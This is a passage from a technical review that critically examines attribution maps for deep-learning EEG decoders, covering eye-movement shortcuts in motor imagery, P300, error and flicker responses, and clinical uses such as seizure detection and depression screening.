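### A shortcut or a wider motor network

Some researchers do not regard relevance outside the motor cortex as a fault. In *Unraveling motor imagery brain patterns using explainable artificial intelligence*, Pérez-Velasco, Marcos-Martínez and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that deep decoders outperform older ones because they use more of the brain. They studied EEGSym, a convolutional network that exploits the symmetry between the hemispheres, on imagery trials from PhysioNet and from a second data set of 62 people who received visual feedback. The input was the three seconds after the cue, recorded from 16 electrodes. On people not in its training data, the network reached 88.6% accuracy on PhysioNet and 90.2% on the second data set.

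They computed approximate Shapley values from gradients, using an all-zero signal as the reference, and averaged them over correctly classified trials. They justified this reference as the average of many background trials, which would be enough for a linear decoder. For a non-linear network, the average output over many trials differs from the output for the average trial, so their scores are closer to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline than to Shapley values.

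The pair F7 and F8, at the sides of the forehead, received 34.3% of the total absolute score, almost twice the 18.1% of C3 and C4. T7 and T8 followed with 10.8%, while F3 and F4, the frontal pair closer to the midline, received only 5.3%. In the PhysioNet data, parietal and occipital electrodes scored highest between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the cue, F7 and F8 between 200 and 500, and C3 and C4 from about 300 to 1,500.

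Pérez-Velasco and colleagues interpret this as a network in which the parietal cortex links visual information to the goal, the prefrontal cortex plans, and the motor cortex carries out the imagined movement. Studies of real movement, some with electrodes in or on the brain, have found a similar hierarchy. The team also picked eight electrodes by their scores, including F7 and F8, and compared them with the eight used in an earlier EEGSym study, which included F3, F4, Cz and Pz. The new set raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.5% on PhysioNet and from 88.4% to 88.7% on the second data set, where the gain was not significant.

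The gain on PhysioNet is good evidence that F7, F8, T7 and T8 together carry useful information about the class. The high score of F7 and F8 cannot simply reflect larger voltages there, because the preprocessing scaled every channel to the same variance in each trial. Neither fact shows where the information comes from. The preprocessing had no step to remove eye activity, and the study did not test for it.

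A glance at the target would produce a similar sequence. The visual cortex responds to the cue first, the eyes move towards it roughly 200 milliseconds after it appears, and the motor rhythms weaken later. A glance would also explain why F7 and F8 score high while neighbouring F3 and F4 score low, since horizontal eye movements are strongest at the sides of the head. A prefrontal source should reach both pairs through volume conduction, although a decoder may use only one of two redundant pairs. The accuracy is also suspicious. On PhysioNet, 108 of 109 people reached 70%, the usual threshold for controlling an interface, in a single session without feedback. Imagery signals are seldom that uniform across people, while most people do look at a target.

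The results for the second data set are less clear. Relevance rose again between 200 and 400 milliseconds after the feedback began, which Pérez-Velasco and colleagues link to human reaction times. But in this phase importance shifted from F7 and F8 to parietal and occipital electrodes. This could reflect the parietal cortex guiding an imagined movement, as they propose, or visual processing of the moving feedback.

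For the left hand, the network's highest scores were at F8 and C3, not at C4. The attribution method probably explains this physiologically odd result, since a baseline of zeros should produce it in a decoder that compares mu power in the two hemispheres.

For PhysioNet, the shortcut is the better-supported explanation. The target's position reveals the class, all six decoders depended more on the control region than on the motor region in imagery, and LaBraM did almost as well with ten electrodes at the sides as with the full set. The shortcut does not explain everything, because the 8–30 Hz filter that Rajpura and Meena used should remove most of the slow eye potential, yet their full model still gave a map that departed from the motor cortex. Muscle activity, which extends into the beta band, or the explanation method could be responsible. Some frontal relevance may also come from a decoder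 that uses eye signals to remove eye artifacts from the central channels.

More attribution maps of the same recordings would not settle whether the decoder uses gaze or motor imagery, because gaze and the imagined hand change together in every trial. An experiment can separate them by placing the cue in the centre of the screen, or by training on one cue position and testing on another, as the handwriting study did with its letters. A weaker check, possible with existing data, is to train a decoder on the eye channels alone and see how much of the accuracy it recovers.

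### Why a central peak is not proof

The OpenBMI results show that a map can look right or wrong without matching the decoder's behaviour. In addition to the expected central peak, EEGNet, LaBraM and NeuroRVQ had frontal relevance, which Širca and colleagues consider consistent with eye movements. REVE and CBraMod had no such frontal relevance. Yet when signals from the forehead and the back of the head were set to zero, EEGNet lost only 1.7 points, while CBraMod lost 7.3, the most of any model. CBraMod may be especially sensitive to zeroed signals, since it had the largest average loss in this test across all data sets, but this sensitivity was not visible in its map.

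Attribution maps also depend on the trials used to compute them. When Širca and colleagues added strong noise to the OpenBMI recordings, the maps of REVE and NeuroRVQ gained frontal relevance, even though they again included only correct and confident trials. The reason may be that eye signals are large enough to remain detectable when noise hides the motor rhythm. If so, a decoder with a plausible map in the laboratory could still rely on eye signals in a noisier room.

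Relevance over the motor cortex can also come from something other than the intended signal. When Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained LaBraM to predict how excited people felt in virtual reality, a cluster of electrodes around Cz stood out in many runs. In a motor imagery study, the same cluster would probably have been taken as confirmation that the decoder used the intended signal. Here, participants reported their feelings by moving a thumb on a touchpad, so the decoder may have picked up the thumb movements. However, a decoder for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, trained with the same kind of thumb reports, lacked the cluster, so they propose a link between excitement and readiness to move. With a balanced accuracy of about 55%, the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

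Removal tests examine the decoder, but on motor imagery recordings AIM and the zero masking of Cui and colleagues favour different attribution methods, so passing one such test gives a method only limited support. Plausibility measures do not examine the decoder. A fixed drawing of the 21 motor electrodes has an earth mover's distance of zero from the expected map, whatever the decoder does. Rajpura and colleagues suggest using their distance during training to push models towards maps that match neuroscience. This might produce better decoders, but it could also teach a network to produce the expected map while still using eye activity, and researchers could then no longer use the map to detect this.

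## Evoked potentials: P300, error responses and flicker responses

For motor imagery, physiology predicts only a scalp region and a broad frequency band, and other signals can occupy both. Evoked potentials allow stricter checks because the experimenter knows when each stimulus appeared, so relevance should follow it by a predictable delay. With a flickering light, the experimenter also chooses the frequency and so knows where the spectral peaks should be before training a decoder.

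### Averaging and its limits

Averaging signed maps over trials works for evoked potentials, though not for motor imagery. If each trial adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a fixed response, averaging $N$ trials reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred trials cut it to a tenth. In *Evaluation of convolutional neural networks using a large multi-subject P300 dataset*, Vařeka (2020) tested classifiers on recordings from 250 schoolchildren. The classifiers got 62% to 64% of single trials right, and 76% to 79% of averaged trials. The neural network did no better than the linear baseline.

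Response delays differ between people, which limits the gain from pooling their maps. If each person's relevance forms a bell-shaped peak with a standard deviation of 50 ms, and the time of the peak varies between people by the same amount, the group average has a standard deviation of 71 ms and only 71% of the height. The loss can be larger for signed scores, because positive and negative values cancel. The error response swings from negative to positive within about 150 ms, so a person who responds that much later has a negative peak where everyone else has a positive one. Aligning each person's map to their own average response before pooling avoids this.

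### P300: the response and the button press

In the photograph experiment, a target image led to both a P300 and a button press. Lawhern and colleagues examined whether EEGNet separates the two, using a version with four temporal filters and one spatial filter for each. They plotted how each filter's output differed between target and non-target trials. Then they zeroed every combination of filters and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC) on a person who had not contributed training data. The AUC was 0.905 with all four filters intact.

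| Filter | Response to targets | AUC without it | AUC with it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow activity at about 500 ms, then a drop in alpha, over the left motor cortex | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| 2 | linked changes in theta and beta | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| 3 | no interpretation offered | 0.891 | 0.820 |
| 4 | slow activity at about 350 ms, like a P300 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

Filter 4 matters most by both measures, which is good evidence that this decoder detects the P300 and not just the hand movement. Filter 1 reaches 0.797 on its own, but it probably reflects the button press, since nearly all participants were right-handed. That signal would be missing in users who cannot press a button.

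Lawhern and colleagues conclude that filters 1 and 4 capture the most important features, because removing the other two leaves an AUC of 0.892. But filters 3 and 4 together reach 0.888, and filter 3 alone beats filter 1. Removing filter 3 lowers the AUC by 0.014 and removing filter 4 lowers it by 0.031, but removing both lowers it by 0.085. The filters can therefore partly replace one another, so single removals understate what each contributes, as they do for neighbouring electrodes. The ranking is based on a removal test, though in one test person, while the names "P300" and "button press" are based on how the plots look.

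### P300: overlapping responses

*Explainability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Enhancing P300-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Oliva, Changoluisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that is partly interpretable by design. Eight people watched six images flash in random order, one of which was their target. A new image appeared every 400 ms, and the decoder classified the full second after each one, so the last 600 ms of every segment also contained the response to the next image. The decoder is a recurrent network, which processes the signal one time step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The researchers added a layer that gives each of the 32 time steps its own weight in the decision, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.80.

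For one person the weights peaked at 375–500 ms, when a P300 is expected, and again at 750–900 ms. Oliva and colleagues suggest that the late peak could reflect either late stages of visual processing or a P300 to the next image, which would arrive about 750 ms into the segment. Because each image appears once per round, a P300 to the next image would indicate that the current image was not the target.

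A third possible explanation is the network's memory. A weight at 800 ms applies to whatever the network remembers at that point, including a P300 that arrived at 400 ms, so the weights show when the network reads out a signal, not when the signal occurred. The gradient × input map for the same person seems to support this, because relevance in target trials fell mostly in the first 625 ms. But target trials are the ones in which the next image evokes no P300, and gradient × input gives a missing signal a score near zero, so the map could miss the network's use of that absence. Comparing non-target images that come just before a target with other non-targets would distinguish the explanations.

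It is equally uncertain which electrodes matter. For one person the largest input weights were at Fp1 and Fp2 on the forehead, and for another at O1, O2 and Pz. Oliva and colleagues attribute this to known differences between people in where the P300 appears. Širca and colleagues also found occipital relevance in their foundation models and treat it as a plausibility check. But input weights describe a filter, which can weight an electrode heavily to cancel noise rather than because the P300 appears there. The 1–12 Hz band that the decoder received keeps much of a blink, so the forehead weights could equally reflect detecting blinks or removing them. All of these interpretations rest on weights and maps, and none was checked with a removal test.

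Faster streams make the overlap much worse. In Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, 43 people searched satellite images shown at ten per second, 6% of which were targets. Nine more images follow each one within a second, so if the order is fully random, about 44% of non-target images have at least one target among the next nine. A decoder that uses a full second of signal must therefore classify many segments that contain a real P300 as non-target, and a relevance peak at 700 ms may come from the response to an image shown 300 ms later.

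### Looking at the target

Li and colleagues also recorded gaze position and pupil size. The decoder had to distinguish two kinds of target from each other and from everything else, so chance was 33.3%. Adding the eye data to the EEG raised balanced accuracy from 64.2% to 69.0%, from 69.3% to 74.4% and from 67.5% to 73.1% in the three search tasks. The combined network also had extra components, so the eye data may not account for the whole gain. In a version that processed the two signals separately until the end, the eye features alone reached only 36% to 38%.

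The images always appeared in the same place, so this is a mild case, but eye signals still carried some information about the target. Forehead electrodes record eye movements even when no eye tracker is used. A P300 map with frontal relevance therefore needs checking against recorded gaze, which data sets like this one allow.

Another solution is to make gaze identical in both classes. In *Anticipation Before Action*, Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in a mixed-reality headset to look at an icon for 750 ms, either to select it or merely to observe it. The signal of interest was the stimulus-preceding negativity, a slow negative drift that builds up while a person waits for an event. When trained and tested on the same person, five networks classified the intention correctly in 73% to 78% of trials on average. The best reached 69% on new people. LIME maps of all five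 highlighted central-parietal and parietal-occipital electrodes, as expected from the physiology.

The matched gaze makes a crude eye-movement shortcut less likely, which no map could have established. The maps are weaker evidence. Chiossi and colleagues report "spatial concentration" values of 0.98 to 0.99 and interpret them as sharp localisation. But they base the measure on entropy, and a normalised entropy of 0.99 means that relevance is spread almost evenly over the electrodes. If the score were instead one minus the normalised entropy, a cluster of eight equally relevant electrodes out of 64 would reach only 0.5. Neither reading fits the focal clusters described in the paper.

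### Error responses: what one trial shows

Cui and colleagues provide the best-tested single-trial explanation of an evoked potential. Their error data came from a P300 speller, which shows the user the letter it has inferred. Each segment contains 6,400 values, recorded at 32 electrodes over the 1.25 seconds after the letter appears. In one trial, the decoder gave the class "error" a probability of 0.96, and the attribution map highlighted a negative peak followed by a positive one, between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. Setting the highlighted 2% of values, about 128, to zero cut the probability to 0.33.

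Zeros are easier to defend here than in motor imagery, because a flat line means roughly "no response". They are still not neutral, because correct feedback evokes a response too. Cui and colleagues chose the trial as an example, so it shows what a good explanation looks like but not how often one occurs. Their sensitivity test gives a better idea of that. On error responses, the correlations between scores and output changes ranged from 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from about 0.7 to 1 for InterpretableCNN. InterpretableCNN's correlations went much lower on motor imagery.

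The same maps showed that in many trials the decoder treated an artefact, the eye blink, as evidence that the feedback was correct. Cui and colleagues suggest that people stared hard at the screen while the letters flashed and blinked in relief once the right one appeared. They recommend removing such blinks from the data. In a speller, a blink after a wrong letter would make the system less likely to undo it.

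This finding is based on inspecting individual maps, made with methods that favour large signals such as blinks. Counting blinks after correct and incorrect feedback would strengthen the evidence, as would subtracting the blink from a trial to see whether the probability of "correct" falls.

Cui and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for drowsy driving, where rapid blinks indicate alertness. Removing them from the recordings lowered accuracy for one driver by about 0.3. Whether an eye signal is an artefact therefore depends on what the interface is supposed to measure.

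### Error responses: peaks that the method can create

Lawhern and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to EEGNet on the same speller data. For one person, they compared the relevance in six correctly classified trials with the average waveform at Cz. The waveform has its positive peak about 325 ms after correct feedback and about 475 ms after incorrect feedback, and the relevance lay close to the peak in both cases. They infer that the network focuses on this peak, which earlier work had linked to the accuracy of error detection.

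The comparison is by eye, and DeepLIFT makes this result more likely because its scores contain the voltage as a factor, so relevance tends to peak wherever the voltage does. Using the plain gradient, or deleting a short window around the peak, would be a fairer test.

The expected pattern is also loosely defined. *A Sliced-Wasserstein Framework on Correlation Matrices for EEG Decoding* (2026) presents gradient maps of another decoder, apparently for the same recordings, with relevance at FCz between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses brain activity and not session-specific artefacts. In Cui and colleagues' example, the relevance lay between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds, and EEGNet's relevance followed the positive peak. The literature describes early, negative and positive components at frontal and central sites, so it can be cited in support of almost any map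 with relevance in the first half-second.

### Flicker responses: frequencies set by design

In *Compact Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Asynchronous Steady-state Visual Evoked Potentials*, Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues (2018) trained EEGNet to identify which of twelve flickering keys a person was looking at. Each key had its own frequency, from 9.25 to 14.75 Hz in steps of 0.5 Hz. Eight electrodes at the back of the head recorded EEG from ten people, and the researchers cut each four-second trial into one-second segments. The network had 96 temporal filters, each one second long, and correctly classified about 80% of the segments from people not in its training data, compared with 8.3% by chance.

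Some of the decoder's temporal filters had narrow peaks near 9 and 14 Hz, within the range of the keys' flicker frequencies. Waytowich and colleagues chose the filters they displayed from one training run, selecting those with clear frequencies, so the plots show that such filters exist but not that the decoder's decisions depend on them.

They also projected the activity of an inner layer onto two dimensions. Segments from trials of the same key formed separate clusters, one for each second of the original trial, although the network had not been trained to tell the seconds apart. They describe this as unexpected and attribute it to the phase of the response. A 12.25 Hz flicker completes 12 and a quarter cycles in a second, so each segment starts a quarter cycle further on than the one before. All twelve frequencies end in .25 or .75, so the phase shifts between segments for every key. The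 clusters show that the layer contains phase information, but not that the classifier uses it.

One-second segments also limit the resolution of a frequency map, because their Fourier components are 1 Hz apart, twice the spacing between the keys' flicker frequencies. Responses at 12.25 and 12.75 Hz both leak into the 12 and 13 Hz components, so even a perfect attribution would highlight the same two frequencies for both keys, in different proportions.

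People select a key in a flicker speller by looking at it, and each key has its own position on the screen, so a decoder with forehead electrodes could recognise the direction of gaze without using the flicker. Waytowich and colleagues avoided this by recording only at the back of the head and keeping only 9 to 30 Hz, which excludes most of the slow eye potential. With wider electrode coverage, swapping the flicker frequencies between positions would test whether the decoder relies on gaze direction.

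### Real harmonics and false ones

The SSVEPformer, a transformer described in *A Transformer-based deep neural network model for SSVEP classification* (2022), receives the spectrum of the EEG instead of the voltages, so its attributions have a frequency axis. Its Grad-CAM weights were clearly higher at the flicker frequency and its harmonics than at other frequencies. The paper treats this as proof that the network uses them, but an untrained network might give a similar map, because Grad-CAM multiplies by the activity inside the network and the recorded spectrum already peaks at those frequencies. Filtering out the flicker frequency, then each harmonic, would show which of them the decision depends on.

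Harmonics in flicker responses make the frequency-doubling error of unsigned maps hard to spot. *SSVEP-Based BCI Wheelchair Control System* (2023) reports that an 8 Hz flicker produced brain responses at 8, 16 and 24 Hz. An unsigned map of a decoder that uses only the 8 Hz response would also peak at 16 Hz, the same frequency as the real harmonic. The 24 Hz peak is more informative, because the absolute value of a pure 8 Hz wave contains 16, 32 and 48 Hz but not 24 Hz. To check the 16 Hz peak, one can Fourier transform the signed gradient of each trial. If the peak remains, the decoder is sensitive to 16 Hz, and removing 16 Hz from all electrodes tests whether that sensitivity affects its decisions.

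The frequencies of the harmonics do not show how much each one matters, so the network in *A Deep Neural Network for SSVEP-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) learns a weight for each of several filtered copies of the signal, which contain different sets of harmonics. These weights are in its first layer. The contribution is the weight times the amplitude, so a large weight does not necessarily mean an important harmonic. Higher harmonics are usually weaker, and the network may be compensating with larger weights.

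Time maps of flicker responses have the reverse problem, because once the response is steady, the design gives no reason to expect one moment to matter more than another. *A Sliced-Wasserstein Framework* also includes an SSVEP decoder, whose gradients were strongest around Oz between 0.25 and 0.75 seconds. The response is expected at Oz, but the time window needs another explanation, such as the slow start of the response or how the decoder handles the ends of the segment.

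### Codes in place of a steady flicker

Some newer interfaces replace the steady flicker with a pseudo-random sequence of light and dark. The brain's response, called a code-modulated visual evoked potential, has a broad spectrum, so there is no single frequency to look for. *Deep Learning Architectures for Code-Modulated Visual Evoked Potentials Detection* (2025) describes a convolutional network that reconstructs the 63-bit code from the EEG and chooses the option with the closest code. It also describes networks that compare pairs of segments.

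A decoder that outputs the stimulus code bit by bit would allow an unusually strict test of attributions, because the experimenter knows when each bit appeared on the screen and the visual response follows after a roughly fixed delay. The relevance map for one bit should therefore look like the map for the previous bit, shifted later by the duration of one bit. If the map stayed in place, it would reflect the signal in general rather than that particular bit. Responses to successive bits overlap, but the experimenter can use the known code to estimate and subtract the overlap, which is not possible in a P300 stream with unknown targets.

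### How the evidence compares with motor imagery

The expected attribution is known more precisely for evoked potentials than for motor imagery, but motor imagery decoders have been tested more rigorously. Suzuki and colleagues compared insertion and deletion curves with random rankings, Širca and colleagues deleted the motor region, and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues retrained their model without the suspicious electrodes. These tests turned a doubt about eye movements into a well-supported objection. For evoked potentials, the only comparable interventions are EEGNet's filter ablation, Cui and colleagues' deletions and the AIM tests, which included error responses and flicker. Ma and Wang ran removal tests on foundation models, but for abnormal recordings, depression and clinical events.

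The claim that a decoder uses an error response between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds is therefore better supported, for the trial in question, than most claims about C3 and C4. Claims about P300 electrodes and flicker harmonics are weaker than their neat maps make them look, but they are easier to test. For example, the direction of a signed P300 map can be checked by adding a small positive deflection, with the scalp distribution of a P300, about 300 ms after the stimulus. This should raise the target score, and if it doesn't, the decoder is using something else. Checking direction is difficult for motor imagery maps that reverse their sign between training runs.

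## Medical and assistive use: what the evidence supports

Most of the decoders described so far used recordings from healthy volunteers, but patients and people with disabilities would depend on the finished systems. *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications* (Lyu, 2026), a review of 275 studies, lists uses that include controlling wheelchairs and communication devices, robotic rehabilitation, detecting epileptic discharges, and monitoring conditions such as depression. A misleading attribution map causes different harm in each use.

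### What a wrong explanation costs

An engineer who audits a speller or wheelchair decoder before release has to judge whether it will work for people unlike those who supplied the training data. If an attribution map shows relevance over the motor cortex but the decoder relies on eye movements, the decoder may pass the audit and then fail for a user whose paralysis affects their eyes. A speller would type wrong letters, and a wheelchair might turn the wrong way. An engineer can also make a decoder worse by removing forehead electrodes that look suspicious, if the decoder used them to cancel blinks.

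In stroke rehabilitation, the decoder's output is part of the treatment. The patient imagines moving the weak hand, and when the decoder detects the attempt, the system moves the hand or gives some other reward. If the decoder responds to jaw clenching, the system rewards clenching, and a plausible but unfaithful attribution map could hide this through weeks of therapy. Plausibility is also harder to judge after a stroke because the cortex where an expert would look for the signal may be damaged. A score such as the earth mover's distance, which measures how far a map lies from the electrodes expected in healthy people, could penalise a decoder that relies on a usable rhythm elsewhere.

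Intensive care units monitor patients with EEG because many seizures there have no visible signs. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, note that every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death, and that treatment ranges from oral medication to anaesthetic drips. If a decoder misclassifies a recording, a convincing attribution map could lead clinicians to accept the error and sedate a patient needlessly or delay treatment. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*, a 2025 review, adds that it is hard to explain why a deep model classifies a given segment as a seizure, so physicians have little they can use as diagnostic evidence.

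The stakes are even higher after a cardiac arrest, when a forecast of recovery can influence whether doctors continue life support. *Deep learning for EEG-based prognostication after cardiac arrest*, a 2023 review, suggests that clinicians could use gradient maps to check whether each patient's forecast rests on meaningful EEG features. The maps it cites highlighted patterns that human experts also use, such as a suppressed background in patients with a poor outcome. This is evidence that the maps are plausible across a group, but checking one patient's forecast requires a faithful map for that patient, and even the methods that do well in removal tests vary widely between single trials.

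In depression screening, a false alarm can lead to a wrong diagnosis and unneeded treatment. An attribution map that resembles the textbook picture of depression makes the error harder to question because the map looks like independent evidence.

### Foundation models on hospital recordings

Ma and Wang ran the broadest faithfulness test on medical EEG, applying their six attribution methods to five foundation models. One task was to separate normal from abnormal recordings among 2,993 sessions from Temple University Hospital. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's channel scores and the measured effect of masking one channel at a time.

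| Model | Integrated Gradients (normal / abnormal) | Occlusion (normal / abnormal) | Grad-CAM (normal / abnormal) | Significant results, all six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.712 / 0.979 | 0.594 / 0.991 | 0.121 / 0.465 | 9 of 12 |
| EEGMamba | 0.591 / 0.712 | 0.991 / 0.900 | 0.238 / 0.185 | 10 of 12 |
| EEGPT | 0.058 / 0.490 | 0.717 / 0.670 | not computable | 6 of 10 |
| LaBraM | −0.146 / 0.551 | 0.720 / 0.627 | 0.384 / 0.256 | 3 of 12 |
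| BIOT | −0.350 / 0.094 | −0.412 / 0.762 | 0.653 / 0.450 | 2 of 12 |

The best results are impressive, with Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME all reaching a correlation of 0.979 for CBraMod on the abnormal class. Occlusion scored slightly higher, but it performs nearly the same operation as the test. For the normal class, CBraMod's correlations fell to between 0.59 and 0.71 for four methods and to 0.279 for LIME. The maps were therefore less reliable for the normal class, which matters in a clinic because a "normal" result ends the investigation.

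An attribution method that works on one model may not work on another. Integrated Gradients is a sound choice for CBraMod but close to useless for BIOT on the same task. Ma and Wang suspect that LaBraM and BIOT have poor results because they learned the task weakly. If so, the correlations should be higher for more accurate models. Whatever the cause, a hospital that replaces its model has to validate the explanations again.

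Ma and Wang rank Grad-CAM worst overall, but its results vary. For BIOT on the normal class, it had the highest correlation of the six methods and the only significant one. On a second data set, of people with and without depression, its correlation for CBraMod was −0.339 for the healthy class and 0.702 for the depressed class. A method whose quality depends this much on the class is unsuitable for clinical use.

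The test used only segments that the model classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, but clinicians most need an explanation when the model is unsure or wrong. The hospital results also apparently include only one person per class, which is too few to show how often a patient's map will be faithful.

After the tests, the framework passes the results and faithfulness scores to a large language model, which writes a report in clinical language. The model's instructions are to relate the highlighted channels and rhythms to the known functions of brain regions and to attach a confidence level to uncertain inferences. The report does not change the scores or the channel ranking, so it adds no evidence about the decoder.

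Using a language model to interpret an attribution map may make the explanation more persuasive. Published studies link almost every brain region and rhythm to something, so a language model asked for the physiological meaning of a map will usually produce one. Ma and Wang do not describe any evaluation of the reports by clinicians. A simple first test would be to shuffle the channel scores and see whether the reports still describe a sensible pattern. If they do, the reports reflect the language model's medical knowledge rather than the decoder.

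### Depression: agreement without a removal test

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) compares five explanation methods on one decoder for major depressive disorder. The 19-electrode recordings came from 70 hospital patients and 70 healthy people. The decoder, InceptionTime, is a convolutional network that applies filters of several lengths in parallel. It classified 91.4% correctly when tested on people whose recordings were not used in training.

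Agreement between the methods' channel rankings was measured with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM agreed at 0.93, and both agreed at 0.87 or more with permutation importance, which shuffles a channel's data between segments. DeepSHAP, which applies DeepLIFT with a set of real recordings as baselines, agreed with the others at only 0.36 to 0.44.

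The 0.93 agreement between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be. As in EEGNet, Grad-CAM at the last block of InceptionTime has no electrode axis, so Šarčević and Frid added gradient × input to get channel scores. Their Grad-CAM ranking is therefore mostly a gradient × input ranking, and gradient × input is closely related to Integrated Gradients. DeepSHAP's low agreement with the other methods may come partly from its baseline of 40 training segments. Without a removal test, nobody can tell whether DeepSHAP or the methods that agree with each other describe the decoder better.

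The maps are also flatter than the published rankings suggest. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every channel has the same score, to nearly 1, when one channel has the entire score. It was between 0.185 and 0.234 for all five methods. The paper describes DeepSHAP's map, which had the lowest value, as the most concentrated, but a low coefficient means the opposite. T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4 top the consensus list but stand out only slightly from the other channels. Averaging over people may have flattened the maps, in which case the list describes few individuals well. The analysis excluded the scores over time because they were too unstable to interpret.

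A faithful map could still mislead here, because the groups differ in more than depression. The depressed men were on average 45 years old and the healthy men 36, and the EEG changes with age. The healthy group took no psychiatric medication, but the description of the patients does not rule it out. If the decoder had learned the effects of age or medication, relevance could appear at the same frontal and posterior electrodes. Separating these effects from depression would require comparing medicated with unmedicated patients, or groups of the same age.

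Depression would also be much less common among the people screened than it was in the study. Suppose the decoder correctly identifies 91% of depressed people and 91% of healthy people, and 5% of those screened are depressed. Of 1,000 people, it would flag about 46 of the 50 who are depressed and about 86 of the 950 who are not. Roughly two out of three people flagged would be healthy, and their results would come with attribution maps too.

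Ma and Wang also studied depression, using recordings from 34 patients and 30 healthy people. For CBraMod, Integrated Gradients gave O1, O2 and T6 strongly positive scores for the healthy class and negative ones for the depressed class. O2 and T6 also top Šarčević and Frid's consensus list, so the two decoders may rely on the same regions. However, Šarčević and Frid took absolute values, so their list cannot show whether activity at O2 counts toward or against a prediction of depression.

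Both papers describe their maps as broadly consistent with the findings of earlier studies, but that standard is easy to meet. One of the best-known proposed markers of depression is frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in alpha power between the left and right forehead. In the maps for CBraMod, frontal alpha was nearly symmetrical, yet Ma and Wang suggest that the model probably uses the asymmetry implicitly. The map does not test the marker if an asymmetrical result would have confirmed it and a symmetrical one does not count against it.

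### Autism: a small and uneven literature

Martelli, Colella and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research*, searched ten databases, as well as reference lists, up to November 2025. Of 301 records, 11 studies met their criteria. These studies had 15 to 293 participants, aged 3 months to 68 years, and used 3 to 129 electrodes. Five did not report cognitive functioning, and six had far more males than females. In the two infant studies, researchers could not use diagnoses at the time of recording, so they inferred risk from family history or early brain signals.

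Several studies that used conventional machine learning linked autism or more severe symptoms to weaker long-range connections involving the frontal region. Another recurring finding is that alpha activity mattered more in infants and gamma activity in older groups. The gamma result needs caution because it could reflect muscle activity, which may differ between groups if one moves more during the recording. Martelli and colleagues reasonably describe the field as preliminary.

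They also report that the features behind the most accurate models were not always stable, and that tuning a model for interpretability gave more consistent patterns across data splits than tuning it for accuracy alone. This matters for medical use because a developer who picks the most accurate model may get the least reproducible explanation.

The review may have left out some of the best evidence, because it excluded studies that relied on ablation or feature importance unless they presented these as part of a formal explainability framework. Ablation tests faithfulness more directly than most attribution maps do. Yet under these criteria, which admitted studies with untested SHAP plots, a study that removed electrodes and measured the drop in performance could have been excluded.

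### Explanations built into the decoder

Researchers can build a decoder whose calculation people can follow, instead of explaining a finished one. Barnett and colleagues built such a network, ProtoPMed-EEG, for intensive care. It sorts EEG segments into seizures, four rhythmic or periodic patterns that resemble seizures, and everything else. They used 50,697 segments from 2,711 patients, labeled by 124 raters, and trained the network on about half of them.

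The decoder compares each new segment with stored examples, called prototypes, which are real EEG segments labelled by at least 20 experts. A convolutional network first turns the segment into a list of 1,275 numbers. The decoder then measures the angle $\theta_j$ between this list and that of each prototype $j$. The score for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c = \sum_j a_{jc}\cos\theta_j ,$$

where $a_{jc}$ is the learned affinity between the prototype and the class. In one published example, a prototype with a similarity of 0.911 and an affinity of 0.430 contributed 0.392 to the score. The user sees the most influential prototypes beside the new segment, with these numbers and the votes of the experts who labelled them. Some prototypes lie between two classes, such as seizure and a periodic pattern, because the experts themselves often disagree. Two raters chose the same label for a segment only 52%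 of the time.

The interpretable network ProtoPMed-EEG had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 for seizures, against 0.86 for the best earlier black-box network, and its results for the other five classes were equal or slightly higher. On recordings from a second hospital, its average fell from 0.91 to 0.85. Adding the prototype layer did not reduce accuracy in the comparison with the earlier network, but this doesn't show that a transparent network could replace a black box entirely, because ProtoPMed-EEG started from the earlier network's trained weights and still contains most of that network.

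Barnett and colleagues describe the explanation as perfectly faithful because the displayed calculation produces the prediction, but this is true only of the last steps. The formula does not show why the network places two segments close together, and they acknowledge that a clinician still has to infer which qualities of the signal mattered. Two segments could be similar because both contain periodic discharges or because both contain the same artefact. An attribution method could help by scoring electrodes and samples by how much they contribute to the similarity, though the resulting map would need the same tests as any other attribution map.

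They also argue that explanations added after training only approximate a model's reasoning and contradict one another. This criticism applies to LIME, but an occlusion score is the exact change in output when part of the input is replaced in a given way. It becomes misleading when readers use it to answer a broader question. Prototypes avoid some of this problem because the reader judges a whole EEG trace instead of interpreting a score for each electrode.

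Transparent parts of a decoder can also mislead. The weights on suppressor channels are fully visible, for example, but a large weight does not mean that the channel carries the brain signal of interest. For a BCI, the most useful built-in constraints are probably those that remove a source of ambiguity, such as leaving out electrodes that record eye movements. The decoder then cannot use those electrodes, so nobody has to infer from an attribution map whether it did.

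### Do explanations help people read EEG?

Barnett and colleagues tested their system with eight users, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of whom were EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 segments twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the system's class predictions and a matching prototype. Three users had assistance in the first round and five in the second. Average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with assistance, and every user was more accurate with it. Users recognised 45% of the seizures alone and 65% with assistance.

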